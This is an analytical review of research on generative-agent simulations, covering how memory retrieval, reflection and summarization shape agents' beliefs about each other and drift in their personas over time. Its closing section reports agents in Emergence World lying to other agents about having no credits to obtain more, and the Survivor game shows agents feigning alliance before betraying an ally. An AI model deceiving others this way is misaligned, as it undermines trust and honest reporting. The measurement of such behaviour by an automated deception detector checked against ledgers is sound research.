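In *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues built a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*, in which GPT-4 agents talk, explore and vote one another out. They extended Smallville's design with a module called Impressions. When an agent first meets someone, the model writes down how that person probably sees the world, the game and the agent itself. It updates the impression at least once per round.

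In 23 eight-player games, agents with the module lasted about as long as agents without it. This is weak evidence about whether the impressions were accurate, because a player can judge everyone correctly and still lose the vote, and Thudium and colleagues did not compare the impressions with what the other agents intended.

They did notice a problem with the evidence behind these beliefs. The agents tended to be agreeable, and even when told to disagree, they usually compromised as the conversation went on. The program stored these friendly exchanges as memories, which changed how the agents saw each other, and they often changed their minds about who their allies were. The beliefs in this game were too generous and too unstable, but an agent could also fail in the opposite way by holding a lasting grudge.

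### A memory biased toward bad events

One way to study grudges is to build them into the memory. In a case study for students, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, place three agents in a cafe in Smallville. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with the same personality traits, and Bernard is their moody and sometimes confrontational manager. Maeve has the standard memory. Dolores's memory adds a fourth term to the retrieval score:

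score = recency + relevance + importance + valence

Valence measures how emotional a memory is, from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies it by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. The invented memories below show how this can affect the results when Dolores's program searches for her relationship with Bernard. In the last column, positive and negative emotions have the same weight.

| Memory of Bernard | Standard score | Emotion (0 to 1) | Score with negativity bias | Score with equal weights |
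| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He showed her how to fix the grinder | 2.0 | 0.1, positive | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| He thanked her for staying late | 1.9 | 0.8, positive | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| He snapped at her over a spilled drink | 1.6 | 0.8, negative | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Maeve would remember the grinder first and Dolores the spilled drink, although both would have the same three memories.

The last column shows a weakness in the comparison. Dolores's memory favours all emotional events over neutral ones, and bad events most of all, so a difference between her and Maeve could come from either bias. A third barista with equal weights would separate the two effects. The two baristas also share a cafe, where Dolores can tell Maeve what she thinks of Bernard, and Bernard may start to treat them differently. Running each version in its own copy of the cafe would keep Dolores from influencing Maeve and make changes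 in Bernard's behaviour easier to study.

The chapter also describes the bias in two ways. In one passage, the program gives negative memories a higher importance score when it creates them, while the formula leaves importance unchanged and adds a separate term. In Smallville, importance also counts towards the threshold for reflection, so the first method would make Dolores reflect sooner after a bad day. The second would change only which memories she retrieves.

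Van Duijn and colleagues say that the bias produces "measurable shifts" in behaviour but report no measurements. A shift alone would not show that Dolores was wrong, since Bernard really is confrontational. She would be overgeneralizing if she concluded that he is always hostile when he was friendly on most days in the log.

Reflection can also reduce the weight an agent gives to bad events. In a simulated family described in *PsychoAgent* (2026), a prompt to reflect lowered the weight of Sara's negative memories from about 0.88 to 0.52, but lowered Bob's only from 0.67 to 0.64. Sara played down the conflict as she reflected. This was a single illustrative run, so the difference between Sara and Bob may be due to chance.

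### Why a wrong belief can last

If Dolores decides that Bernard is hostile, she may plan her breaks for when he is out. She then misses the mornings when he is in a good mood, so her view of him doesn't change. This is the self-reinforcing error described earlier, but about a person instead of a software service.

When agents can't avoid each other, their views seem to change easily. In a smaller *Project Sid* experiment, an agent shared an enclosed room with three characters. One of them, Lila, was affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again, and the agent's view of her followed each change. But Lila expressed her feelings openly and the agent couldn't leave, which made it about as easy as possible for the agent to correct its view.

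Some designs make avoidance more harmful. Smallville writes a new summary of a neighbour whenever it needs one, so a bad impression can fade as other memories overtake it. The system in *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) stores each agent's relationship with another and its feeling about them, and updates both after they talk. The stored versions go into the prompt that writes their next conversation and into the prompt for the update that follows. An agent that dislikes someone therefore brings the dislike into the conversation that could correct it, and if the two never talk, this update doesn't happen.

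Politeness can keep an agent from learning what another agent believes about it. When Sam tells Tom that he is running for mayor, Tom calls it "great news". If this is the same Tom who dislikes Sam, Sam has no reason to ask what he has done wrong, and Tom never hears Sam's side.

Researchers who read only the dialogue can also miss hostile intentions. In one *Survivor* game with three players left, Akua and Jamal, who had long worked together, each assured Marisol at length that they trusted her and were committed to an alliance with her. Both then voted her out. The vote revealed a preference that their conversations had concealed. Few events in a town like Smallville force an agent to choose so openly.

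### What a better test would record

There is little direct evidence of overgeneralized beliefs about other agents. None of these experiments follows a belief from the first encounter through later reflections to the agent's behaviour and checks it against the truth at each stage. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers usually validate such simulations by checking for consistent roles and plausible conversation, checks that an agent with a wrong opinion of its neighbour can easily pass. Cost has probably also discouraged researchers from repeating experiments, since a single *Survivor* game cost about $350.

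A useful log would save every summary an agent makes of another agent, along with the query, the retrieved memories and their scores, and the action that followed. It would also record all of the other agent's behaviour towards everyone. Researchers could then count the separate encounters behind Dolores's belief that "Bernard is hostile" and compare them with all of Bernard's behaviour. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) similarly argues that agents need coherent reasoning traces and beliefs that evolve predictably.

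The truth about other agents can also come from data outside the simulation. *Subjective-Graph LLM Agents for Simulating Uncertainty in Classroom Social Perception* (2026) uses the real score histories of 482 middle-school students. Its agents see only their own part of the friendship network and talk to a few classmates at a time. The program also records how uncertain each belief is, which is useful, although the researchers don't treat that number as a validated result.

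To find out why a belief lasts, researchers would need to control what the agent experiences. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of conformity, places one live model among scripted peers, because real model peers would put different pressure on it in every trial. In the same way, a scripted Bernard could snap at Dolores once and then always be kind. In half the runs she could avoid him, and in the other half her shifts would bring them together every day. If her bad opinion lasted only when she could avoid him, avoidance would be the likely cause. If it also survived weeks of kindness, the more likely cause would be how her memory selects and summarizes what he did.

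## How an agent's persona changes over time

The friendly conversations that shape an agent's opinion of its neighbours can also change how it describes itself. Park and colleagues noticed this in Isabella Rodriguez. While she was planning her Valentine's Day party, other agents suggested ideas such as a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. These didn't fit her interests or character, but she rarely said no. When a researcher later asked if she liked English literature, she replied that she was "very interested in literature" and had been looking for ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

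Her answer is weaker evidence of a changed persona than it seems, because the question was leading. Park and colleagues don't report asking her the same question before the simulation, or asking about a subject that nobody had raised. An agent that accepts nearly every suggestion might also have said it was interested in geology, if asked.

When asked an open question about what inspired him most at the time, Klaus Mueller named his research and creative writing, then an interest in "local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature". He also mentioned Abigail's art project and Jennifer Moore's passion for art. This is an odd list for a sociology student, and much of it resembles other residents' concerns. John and Tom discuss local politics, John runs a pharmacy, and Wolfgang is interested in mathematical music composition. The creative writing may come from Ayesha,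 whose ideas for writing workshops Klaus compliments elsewhere.

In the same interview, however, Klaus introduces himself as a sociology student who is passionate about social justice and researching gentrification. He still spends most of a typical weekday in the library. Klaus probably retrieved different memories for the two questions, with "right now" favouring recent conversations and the request for an introduction favouring his studies. A researcher would therefore have found a lot of drift by asking only about his inspirations, but almost none by asking only for an introduction.

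### From one conversation to the next

Park and colleagues don't publish the memories behind Isabella's answer, but their design could turn her politeness into an interest in a few steps. Suppose a neighbour suggests the Shakespeare reading, the model writes an enthusiastic reply for Isabella, and her program saves the conversation as an observation. In the next round of reflection, the model uses that observation to infer that she enjoys literature.

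When the program next rebuilds Isabella's self-summary, "Isabella enjoys literature" has a good chance of being included because it matches the query about her core characteristics much better than a record of her serving coffee does. She may then bring up books herself, and the new conversation seems to confirm her interest. In the same way, Klaus returns to the library because his summary describes him as a devoted researcher.

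Isabella's neighbours can also reinforce her beliefs about herself. If she praises Shakespeare to Tom, his program can store a memory that she loves literature and put it in his prompt the next time they meet. Tom then asks what she has been reading, and the model has to write her answer. The belief would stay in Tom's memory even if it were removed from Isabella's.

New reflections soon outnumber the seed memories. John's opening paragraph produces ten seed memories, and most of them describe his relationships rather than his character. After two days, an agent will have at least 20 reflections. Some concern other people, but even if only a third were about the agent itself, they would outnumber the few seed memories about it.

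A search for core characteristics will probably still return the seed memories among its results, and the agent's listed traits stay in every self-summary. Klaus's introduction stayed steady, as one would expect if searches kept returning his original description.

### Three possible causes

Isabella may have absorbed her neighbours' interests into her self-description as they talked about them. Or the model's training may have made her agreeable. Park and colleagues suggest that her cooperativeness came from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Her original persona may also have lost its influence because she accumulated so many new memories, whatever those memories were about.

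These causes can work together. Training makes the model agree to the Shakespeare reading, agreeing creates a memory of literary enthusiasm, and such memories crowd out the seeds as they accumulate. But if a researcher changes one part of the simulation, the results should differ depending on the cause. The experiments in this table are hypothetical.

| Change to the simulation | If Isabella absorbs interests | If training makes her agreeable | If new memories crowd out the seeds |
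| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her neighbours love mathematics, not books | She takes up mathematics | She is equally agreeable | Her original interests fade as before |
| She spends the two days alone | She gains no new interests | She still agrees with the interviewer | Her original interests still fade |
| Every prompt includes her full opening paragraph | She still gains new interests | She is equally agreeable | Her original interests stop fading |
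| A model with less training to please writes her lines | She still picks up some interests | She turns down more suggestions | Her original interests fade as before |

If the last change also ended her new interests, the model's agreeableness would probably be why she absorbed them as well.

Another way to separate the causes is to look at where a whole town ends up. Both absorption and training can make agents more alike, but only training has a destination of its own. In a simple model, an agent's warmth w moves part of the way towards the town's average m and part of the way towards the language model's default D at each step:

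next w = w + a · (m − w) + b · (D − w)

Here a is the strength of absorption and b is the pull of training. For example, a town of gruff characters might have an average warmth of 3 out of 10, while the model's default is 8. With a = 0.10 and b = 0, the characters become more alike, but their average stays at 3. With b = 0.05, the average rises to 5.0 after ten steps and 7.6 after fifty, even if nobody in the town started above 5. Over those first ten steps, the differences between characters shrink to a fifth of their original size.

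The numbers are invented, but the comparison is practical. If a town of unpleasant characters becomes pleasant, the agents can't have learned to be pleasant only from one another.

### Evidence for a pull towards agreeableness

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) compared simulated group chats with human ones. They gave agents social roles and had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families write the conversations. The models' messages were more positive than the human ones, and consecutive messages were closer in meaning. The simulated conversations also grew more repetitive over the first 30 turns.

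Bian and colleagues looked for a source of the bias in preference data, which developers use to train models. These data are human or automatic judgements about which of several answers is better. The preferred answers tended to be more positive and more repetitive in meaning, which fits the idea that training causes the bias. This doesn't prove that idea, because the researchers did not train a model on different data and compare the results.

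Their study also shows that a persona can be idealized before a simulation starts. When the models invented the social roles, 27 to 62 percent were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with 10 percent of workers worldwide. A town full of cooperative professionals at the end of a simulation may have started that way, so a researcher needs to measure the population at both points.

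They also found that topics from the first seven turns kept more influence over the models' conversations than over human ones, which complicates the explanation that new memories crowd out old ones. A Shakespeare reading suggested early in a chat could dominate the rest of it. This effect was weaker in o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner, two models designed for step-by-step reasoning.

A better test of whether a persona has changed starts with an unfriendly one, because positive chats alone could come from characters who were cheerful from the start. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that sarcastic personas became less adversarial during long conversations, especially with the DeepSeek and GPT models. Cold personas became warmer over 100 turns with all three models tested. The assigned personas can't have caused these changes, because the changes went against them.

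*Persistent Personas?* (2025) also compares models given a persona with the same models without one. As dialogues grew longer, the models with personas showed less of the character's knowledge and style, and the quality of their general answers moved towards that of the models without personas. They lost more of the character in dialogues with a task to complete than in dialogues about the persona. If this carries over to Smallville, Isabella would lose more of her character when planning a party than when chatting about herself.

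In these experiments, it is hard to tell a fading persona from a pull towards the model's default manner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a common explanation, that the opening instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. If so, the accumulated text would weaken the persona, and the model would fall back on the manner it learned in training.

However, a persona that drifts isn't always replaced by the default assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long programming sessions in which the assistant was the assigned character, and 17 drifted substantially away from it, which a pull towards the assistant can't explain. Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, did not reliably reset the drift, probably because a summary can carry the changed style forward.

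Smallville's program builds each prompt afresh around the agent's self-summary instead of adding to one growing conversation. The persona therefore can't fade simply because its description is thousands of words back. It can still fade if the summary changes, which these chat experiments do not test.

Telling agents to disagree may not help much either. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which instructions that encouraged debate made the agents' personas less stable.

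### MicroVerse: agents that edit their own profiles

Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, studied persona change more directly by giving each agent a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Each agent has two copies, a fixed original and a current version that starts out identical but that the agent can edit. Both appear in every prompt, which rules out the version of the crowding explanation in which the starting persona drops out of the prompt.

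Claude Haiku 4.5 plays all 25 characters, who range from deeply helpful to ruthless. They live on a desert grid of 50 by 50 cells and see only two cells in each direction. At each step, an agent takes one action, such as moving, talking, trading or attacking. Its water runs down constantly, and it dies if the water reaches zero. A machine at the centre of the map, called the siphon, produces about 37 units of water per step.

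The agents write their own memories and, as in Smallville, start reflecting when the total importance of those memories reaches a threshold. The model then receives both profiles and the most important memories, draws conclusions, and decides whether to revise the current profile, though according to the prompt most reflections change nothing.

Ng and colleagues ran nine pilot simulations, three at each of three levels of water use. Each ran for up to 300 steps with a threshold of 60. The agents added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 of them (24 percent) concerned self-deception, more than any other subject. Sela, a teacher searching for her lost students, resolved not to lie to herself about being afraid. Drusa, a cult leader, added the boundary "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power."

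The longest example is Hale, a water trader whose original profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity". In six of the nine runs, he died before he could reflect. In one of the others, he revised his profile five times, and his final personality included being "capable of self-deception" because he had decided that he kept reorganizing his activities instead of changing his conduct. He completed no trades in that run, so success at trading can't have prompted the revisions.

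The phrase "self-deception" appears nowhere in the prompts, so the agents didn't copy it from them. But Ng and colleagues point out that showing someone an old and a new profile encourages them to tell a story about change, and the model's training may favour this kind of language. The importance scale could also have contributed. It gives a 9 for "coming to the edge of a core boundary" and a 10 for betraying or upholding a central value, which makes moral episodes more likely to trigger a reflection and to appear in it.

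Some characters also had the theme from the start. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added a boundary against excusing inaction by calling it strategy. One of her original values was to trust no one fully, "least of all myself", so the new boundary looks more like an elaboration of her persona than a departure from it.

Ng and colleagues predicted that ruthless agents would add boundaries protecting others more often than helpful agents would add antisocial ones, which would suggest the influence of training. In one control run, the seven ruthless agents had a net gain of one boundary protecting others, after the researchers merged close paraphrases and removed boundaries that concerned only the agent itself. Before these corrections, the overall gain was nine, which overstated the support for the prediction. Mire, who began with no boundaries, added five in that run, but only one protected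 anyone else.

A separate experiment varied the reflection threshold over 40 steps, with one run per setting.

| Threshold | Agents alive at the end | Agents that revised their profile | Average step of first revision | Net gain in rules protecting others, ruthless agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 12 of 25 | 5 | 18.6 | 2 |
| 80 | 17 of 25 | 2 | 27.0 | 2 |
| 150 | 10 of 25 | 1 | 35.0 | 0 |

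A higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to reflect, so it should lead to fewer and later revisions. However, even if the agents in each run were independent, a difference between five and one out of 25 would arise by chance about one time in five. Only eight of the 75 agents across all three settings revised their profiles, which is too few to tell whether the threshold affects what the revisions contain.

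Deaths make the water experiment hard to interpret as well. In the first set of pilot runs, nine agents changed their boundaries at the lowest level of water use and four did at each of the higher levels. Agents in harsher conditions had less time to reflect before they died, so this difference may not mean that hardship makes personas more stable. Even at the lowest level, agents read in the prompt that there is too little water for everyone, although 37 units per step would cover the basic use of 25 agents at one unit each.

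The most important missing comparison is a run without personas. If agents with no assigned character wrote the same rules about self-deception, the rules probably came from the model and the prompts. Ng and colleagues list this run as future work, along with one where water is plentiful and one where the reflection prompt hides the original profile. They also used only one model, and the categories partly depend on one person's coding.

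The results mainly describe what agents wrote about themselves. The environment doesn't enforce the boundaries, so Drusa could renounce spiritual manipulation and still practice it. MicroVerse saves every action, so researchers could check whether agents behaved differently after a revision, but the published results don't include this check.

### Companions that lose their character

An AI companion is meant to stay the same character to one user for months. It would absorb traits from that one person, whose tastes and opinions fill most of its memory. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates such companions for behavioural drift and persona collapse, which here means losing the distinct character the companion is supposed to keep.

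*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona collapse" in a different sense, to describe models that present the same stable, helpful character to everybody when different situations call for different ones. A companion could have both problems if it replaced its own personality with the standard assistant's.

How well an agent keeps its persona seems to depend on where the system stores it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, no longer contains the persona but the conversation still contains plenty of the character's words. It concludes that the system prompt is a particularly robust way to maintain the persona. Without the persona there, the character's continuity depends on what happens next in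 the conversation. The agent may also seem to return to the character's usual voice without enacting the persona again, so the experiments measure the two separately.

Some designers want a companion to change. *AutoPal* (2024) reports that a companion had more natural and personal conversations when it adapted its persona to the user than when its persona was fixed. Isabella's new interest in literature would be a success by that standard if the user loved books. But the test conversations averaged only 23 turns, so they don't show whether such a companion would still have a recognizable character after a year of adapting.

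### Self-locking

An agent's persona can also become too fixed. Li (2026) calls this self-locking in *AutoPersonas*. The model keeps producing plausible new events for a character, but the character's life narrows to the same places, shallow relationships and unresolved decisions.

Li, who works for the company Latrix, gives two reasons why a character's events become repetitive. Models tend to generate the most probable kinds of event, such as familiar routines. The system also keeps putting the character's current state, memories and surroundings into the prompt, so each new event resembles them, an effect Li calls "context gravity". New events are then summarized, and the summaries shape later events.

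To measure this, Li had eight models generate 40 days of a character's life, 1,600 events in total. Averaged over rolling five-day periods, between 95 and 98 percent of the actions repeated a category. Every model had passed 90 percent by day 11. Under a second coding by broader theme, 79 to 88 percent were repeats. In a test with one model, making its output more random changed how often each kind of action appeared but added no new kinds.

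Li reports these percentages without the human comparison they need. A person with a job and a family also repeats most categories of action every week, and broad categories make repetition almost unavoidable. It is more worrying that a character stopped resolving decisions than that she repeated routines such as eating breakfast.

Li also reports a remedy that reduced theme repetition from 61.8 to 39.4 percent over 40 days and raised the number of different themes from 55 to 103. Latrix keeps the method secret, so other researchers can't check why it worked.

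The same loop can produce both drift and self-locking, although they look like opposites. A few conversations might first interest Isabella in literature. Once that interest is in her self-summary, it leads to more literary conversations, which may make the new persona hard to change. A short simulation would show the change if it covered those first conversations, but it would show a very stable character if it started a week later.

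### Development or drift?

Not every difference from an agent's opening paragraph is an error, because people change too. Someone who plans a reading with friends may discover that she likes Shakespeare, or she may politely claim more interest than she has. A researcher should call Isabella's change development only if her memory stream contains the experience behind it and the change is in proportion to that experience. One pleasant conversation about a reading supports "Isabella is open to a literary evening" better than "Isabella is very interested in literature".

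The change should also depend on who she was before. If a sociable host and a bad-tempered mechanic both became enthusiastic about literature after the same conversation, the model's tendencies would explain this better than either character's history. Finally, a new interest should affect what she does when nobody is asking about it. For example, she might go to the library on a free afternoon.

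*E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns some of these ideas into measurements. It simulates people's work and home lives, keeping each character's background, personality, habits and long-term aspirations fixed while letting shorter-term goals, plans, interests and relationships change. An event affects a character only once the character can observe it. For example, a researcher changes her plan after a failed experiment, but her collaborator changes his only after he hears about it.

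A language model then judges whether each change follows from the character's experience. It checks for unsupported changes, missed adaptations (experiences that should have made a difference but didn't), and spillover (changes that spread to unrelated parts of the character's life). Gong and colleagues simulated ten people for 60 days and compared the system with four simpler methods that prompt a model to write the days directly.

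| Measure | E²Sim | Four simpler methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes consistent with experience (0 to 100) | 52.1 | 47.8 to 56.5 |
| Missed adaptations | 27.4% | 29.1 to 35.6% |
| Spillover | 54.0% | 47.2 to 56.2% |
| Near-duplicate actions | 22.3% | 60.5 to 73.5% |

The clearest improvement is reduced repetition, which also supports Li's claim that directly generated lives become stuck. There is little sign that E²Sim's characters change for better reasons. Two of the simpler methods scored at least two points higher on consistency with experience, and unsupported changes were about equally common with all five methods. Gong and colleagues ran each method only once, and GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote the days and judged them.

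When choosing between possible outcomes, the model also favoured good ones over setbacks that might give a character a reason to change. It did so even after the researchers told it to consider failure, so they had the system pick an outcome at random. In a 14-day test without the random choice, the share of actions that did not go as intended fell from 49 to 19 percent. An agent whose plans nearly always succeed has little reason to reconsider them, so the model's bias towards good outcomes can limit development as well as cause drift.

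Another 14-day test shows why consistency is a poor goal by itself. Gong and colleagues stopped the characters from forming new goals. By the second week, the characters had no active project in 30 percent of time periods, compared with 1 percent in the full system, and the average length of new chains of events fell from 8.7 actions to 2.0. Yet the score for changes consistent with experience rose from 53.6 to 58.5.

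## Reflection in larger and longer agent societies

The Smallville simulation ran for two game days, and each agent reflected only about four to six times. Later simulations run for longer or contain many more agents. If reflections based on earlier reflections become less faithful to events, the effect should be easier to see over a simulated decade than over two days.

Four projects from 2026 cover most of the range in population and duration. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. *Agentopia* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows 100 agents as they pursue goals and relationships over ten simulated years. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) adapts that system to run five agents on a single consumer graphics card. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial economy that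 opened to the public in August 2025 and whose users have created and instructed tens of thousands of agents.

| System | Scale | What it summarizes, and when | What happens to raw memories | What researchers reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallville | 25 agents, 2 game days, gpt-3.5-turbo | Retrieved memories, two or three times a day | They stay in the memory stream | Embellishments found but not counted; persona drift not measured |
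| Emergence World | 10 agents per world, 15 days, four models | Experiences, in diaries that agents write when they choose; also compressed summaries of experiences and conversations | A log keeps every event, but agents can delete their own memories | False claims to other agents counted; accuracy of memories and drift from assigned roles not measured |
| Agentopia | 100 agents, 10 simulated years, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Each week, in a diary; each agent's profile, once a year | Older diaries leave the prompt, except for details the agent has copied elsewhere | Hallucination acknowledged as an open problem |
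| Agentopia port | 5 agents, 50 to 52 simulated weeks, Qwen3-8B | Each week, once it is more than five weeks old; later, blocks of those summaries | Records stay on disk, but agents see full logs of only the last five weeks | Repeated wording measured; invention, overgeneralization and persona drift not measured |
| AIvilization | Tens of thousands of agents, months of public operation | Results of actions, when a plan ends; the agent's portrait, after meaningful experiences | A short-term buffer holds recent actions, and a diary records events | Portraits changed coherently; agents with more human steering had larger short-term updates |

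Project Sid, the 2024 *Minecraft* simulation, also departs from Smallville's design by using social modules to track other agents' feelings and intentions. A Smallville agent has to infer these from its memories whenever it needs them.

### Rewriting over a simulated lifetime

Simulated years are a poor measure of how much an agent has experienced. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Agentopia*, a full run takes 567,000 model calls and 13.7 billion tokens. With 100 agents and 520 weeks, that is about 11 calls per agent per week to cover planning, conversations, activities and the diary. In the original version, an agent can do one solo activity a day and may repeat the same one on several weekdays. An Agentopia year therefore contains far fewer distinct events than a year of Smallville days would.

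How often a memory is rewritten depends more on the system's design than on the number of simulated years. In Agentopia, only recent diaries stay in the agent's prompt, so the agent no longer sees important details from older ones unless it has copied them into scratchpad files. A model also revises each agent's profile once a year.

Suppose a detail from an agent's first year enters its diary, then the first revised profile, and then goes through nine more revisions. By the end of the decade, a model has rewritten it 11 times. At the hypothetical error rate of 5 percent per step used earlier for reflection trees, the chance that it is still intact is 0.95¹¹, or 57 percent. Newer diaries could correct mistakes, but they can't restore a first-year detail that the agent no longer sees.

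Luo's port avoids this long chain. When a week is more than five weeks old, a model summarizes it from the event log in about 200 words. Later, the model condenses blocks of these summaries into milestones of about 50 words. A milestone is therefore two steps from the log, however old the events are, and at the same error rate it has a 90 percent chance of being intact.

The drawback is heavy compression. After a simulated year, each agent had 47 weekly summaries and an average of six milestones. Six milestones total about 300 words, which leaves little room for the conditions under which something was true. "Klaus worked late in the week before his deadline" could easily become "Klaus works late". The port thus lowers the risk of accumulated errors but raises the risk of overgeneralization, although Luo measured neither.

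AIvilization revises its agents' portraits much as the model kept rewriting its own lessons in the default version of the puzzle experiments. Each portrait has fields for beliefs, values, personality, mood, habits and a diary. When an agent reflects, the model receives the current portrait along with recent actions, social summaries and diary entries, and writes a new version. An unsupported trait in one portrait can therefore carry over into the next.

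Fan and colleagues report that portraits stayed coherent across 484,823 recorded transitions. This result is useful, but coherent portraits can still be inaccurate. Suppose each revision keeps 99 percent of the previous portrait. Consecutive versions would look almost identical, yet only about 37 percent of the original would remain after 100 revisions. Smooth changes could also have no basis in what happened to the agent.

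Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a related problem in agents that pass work from one session to the next. Within a session, an agent that notices a contradiction can often check its action log. After enough summaries, only a conclusion such as "That issue has been resolved" survives, and the next agent accepts it. If information is missing, the agent may invent a plausible explanation and treat it as fact. Agents in Luo's port have the same problem with anything older than five weeks, because the full log is on disk but not in their prompts.

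Long summaries can also hide problems from researchers. Li, who measured repetition in simulated lives in *AutoPersonas*, argues for checking those lives day by day because weekly or yearly summaries can conceal decisions that a character never makes. In Li's compressed three-year simulation, small changes also failed to add up to larger ones, and relationships didn't last. A yearly profile could easily describe such a character as "gradually growing closer to her colleagues" if nobody checked the individual days.

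### Labels and beliefs that stay in the prompt

Emergence World permanently keeps some of an agent's conclusions in its prompt. An agent can give another resident one of 20 labels, such as collaborator, rival or best friend. The agent's prompt then includes the label, a level of trust, an emotional tone, a short rationale and the number of times the two have interacted.

The rationale and the count improve on a bare label because they show the model whether "rival" rests on two meetings or fifty. But the count doesn't show how many of those meetings were hostile. The label also stays until the agent changes it, so one quarrel could keep another agent labelled a "rival" long after it ended.

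Akkil and colleagues measured how many relationships the agents labelled and how varied the labels were. In the world where Gemini 3 Flash played every agent, residents declared 43 of the 90 possible one-way relationships. Agents played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only 5 of the 20 label types. These figures don't show whether the labels fit the agents' behaviour.

Agents in Emergence World can also add beliefs about themselves to a section of the prompt called the soul, which contains "core identity truths that override all other context". The prompt includes an instruction to use this section very rarely. The soul could keep many new memories from changing a persona, but it would also preserve a mistake. If Isabella had written "I live for literature" there after one pleasant conversation, that entry would count for more than weeks of ignoring books. She could remove it, but would first need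 a reason to doubt it.

Agents can delete ordinary memories as well. A researcher can still check a belief against the original event in the simulation's database, but the agent might have lost the memory that could have corrected the belief.

### Events that a model wrote

A longer simulation also contains more events that a language model made up. In Luo's port, the same Qwen3 model plays the five agents, determines how their activities turn out, scores their health and writes their memory summaries. A summary can therefore match the log perfectly even though the model's tendencies shaped the year's events.

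The health scores suggest one such habit. Physical health starts at 80 out of 100 and depends on sleep, food and illness. Over three runs and 770 agent-weeks, no agent's weekly score fell below 80. Mental health starts at 70 and dipped as low as 53, but every agent finished at 70 or above. Gong and colleagues found a similar preference for good outcomes in *E²Sim*. An agent in such a world might conclude that it is resilient, and its records would support that conclusion, even though the agent had hardly been tested.

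About 10 percent of the activity records in the log were also missing at least one response. The model had to summarize these weeks anyway, so it could have filled the gaps with plausible details. Luo judged a few of the summaries to be grounded in their context, but did not count how many contained something the log didn't support.

Emergence World shows how agents can build on an error in their environment. In the mixed world, where four different models played the residents, the agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The town hall's administrator, itself a language model, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol and a duty to preserve the town's founding history, and two of them published a welcome letter.

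An agent that wrote in its diary that Lux was coming would have drawn a fair conclusion from the official record. The error came from the environment, and better reflection alone wouldn't have fixed it. An agent could have found the error by checking the list of residents in its own prompt, but preparing for someone who hasn't arrived yet isn't irrational.

Akkil and colleagues describe the Gemini world as a "shared hallucination with sustained conflict". Its agents kept up elaborate stories that had no basis in the verifiable state of the world. The label suggests that an invented detail can become common knowledge, but it applies to the society as a whole. It doesn't show how many false memories there were, or which agents believed the stories and which were playing along.

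Critics have questioned whether conversations written by models resemble real social life. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found that simulations went better when a single model knew everything and wrote all the characters than when each character had only its own information. Success in the first setting can be misleading because it is unrealistic: people don't know what others are thinking.

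Giving each agent its own memory, as the societies in the table do, partly addresses this criticism. Even when all the agents use the same model, separate calls share only what the program puts in their prompts, so the agents aren't omniscient. But an environment model that arranges meetings and decides their outcomes may have access to several characters' goals, and it could bring the characters together more smoothly than would happen in real life.

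Li raises a different objection, that Smallville and Agentopia both place their agents in a closed world whose designers supply the locations, roles and opportunities. Li is developing a competing system, but by Li's account the Agentopia researchers concede some related limits: hallucination remains unsolved, their environment is hard to match to a real society, agents take turns instead of perceiving events in real time, and all social feedback comes from models.

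Agentopia also uses its simulated lives as training data. The researchers defined a "life reward" meant to reflect human well-being and trained the model on the lives that scored well. According to DAIR.AI, 15.9 percent more peers liked the trained agents, and the agents' score for character fidelity on a separate role-playing test rose by 16.4 percent. The results are encouraging, but a role-playing test doesn't show whether a character keeps its persona for ten years. Rewarding agents for doing well socially could also strengthen their tendency to become agreeable, though this is an inference from the method, and the fidelity result suggests the opposite.

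### Checking thousands of lives

Each Smallville agent had about four human evaluators who could read its memories. That becomes impractical in a larger society. A ten-year Agentopia run produces about 52,000 weekly diaries. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person more than 4,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and checking them against events would take longer.

Researchers can have another model read the logs, but they still need independent records to check its findings. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for deception in every logged action, then checked what it found against account balances, votes and other data.

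| World | Statements flagged as deception | Confirmed | False alarms | Impossible to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The researchers set aside eleven of the confirmed cases in the Claude world because they belonged to two experiments that the agents had openly declared. In most of the other 18, agents claimed to have no credits left and begged for more, though the ledger showed they had some. Faulty memory is unlikely to explain these claims, because each agent's prompt shows its true balance every turn.

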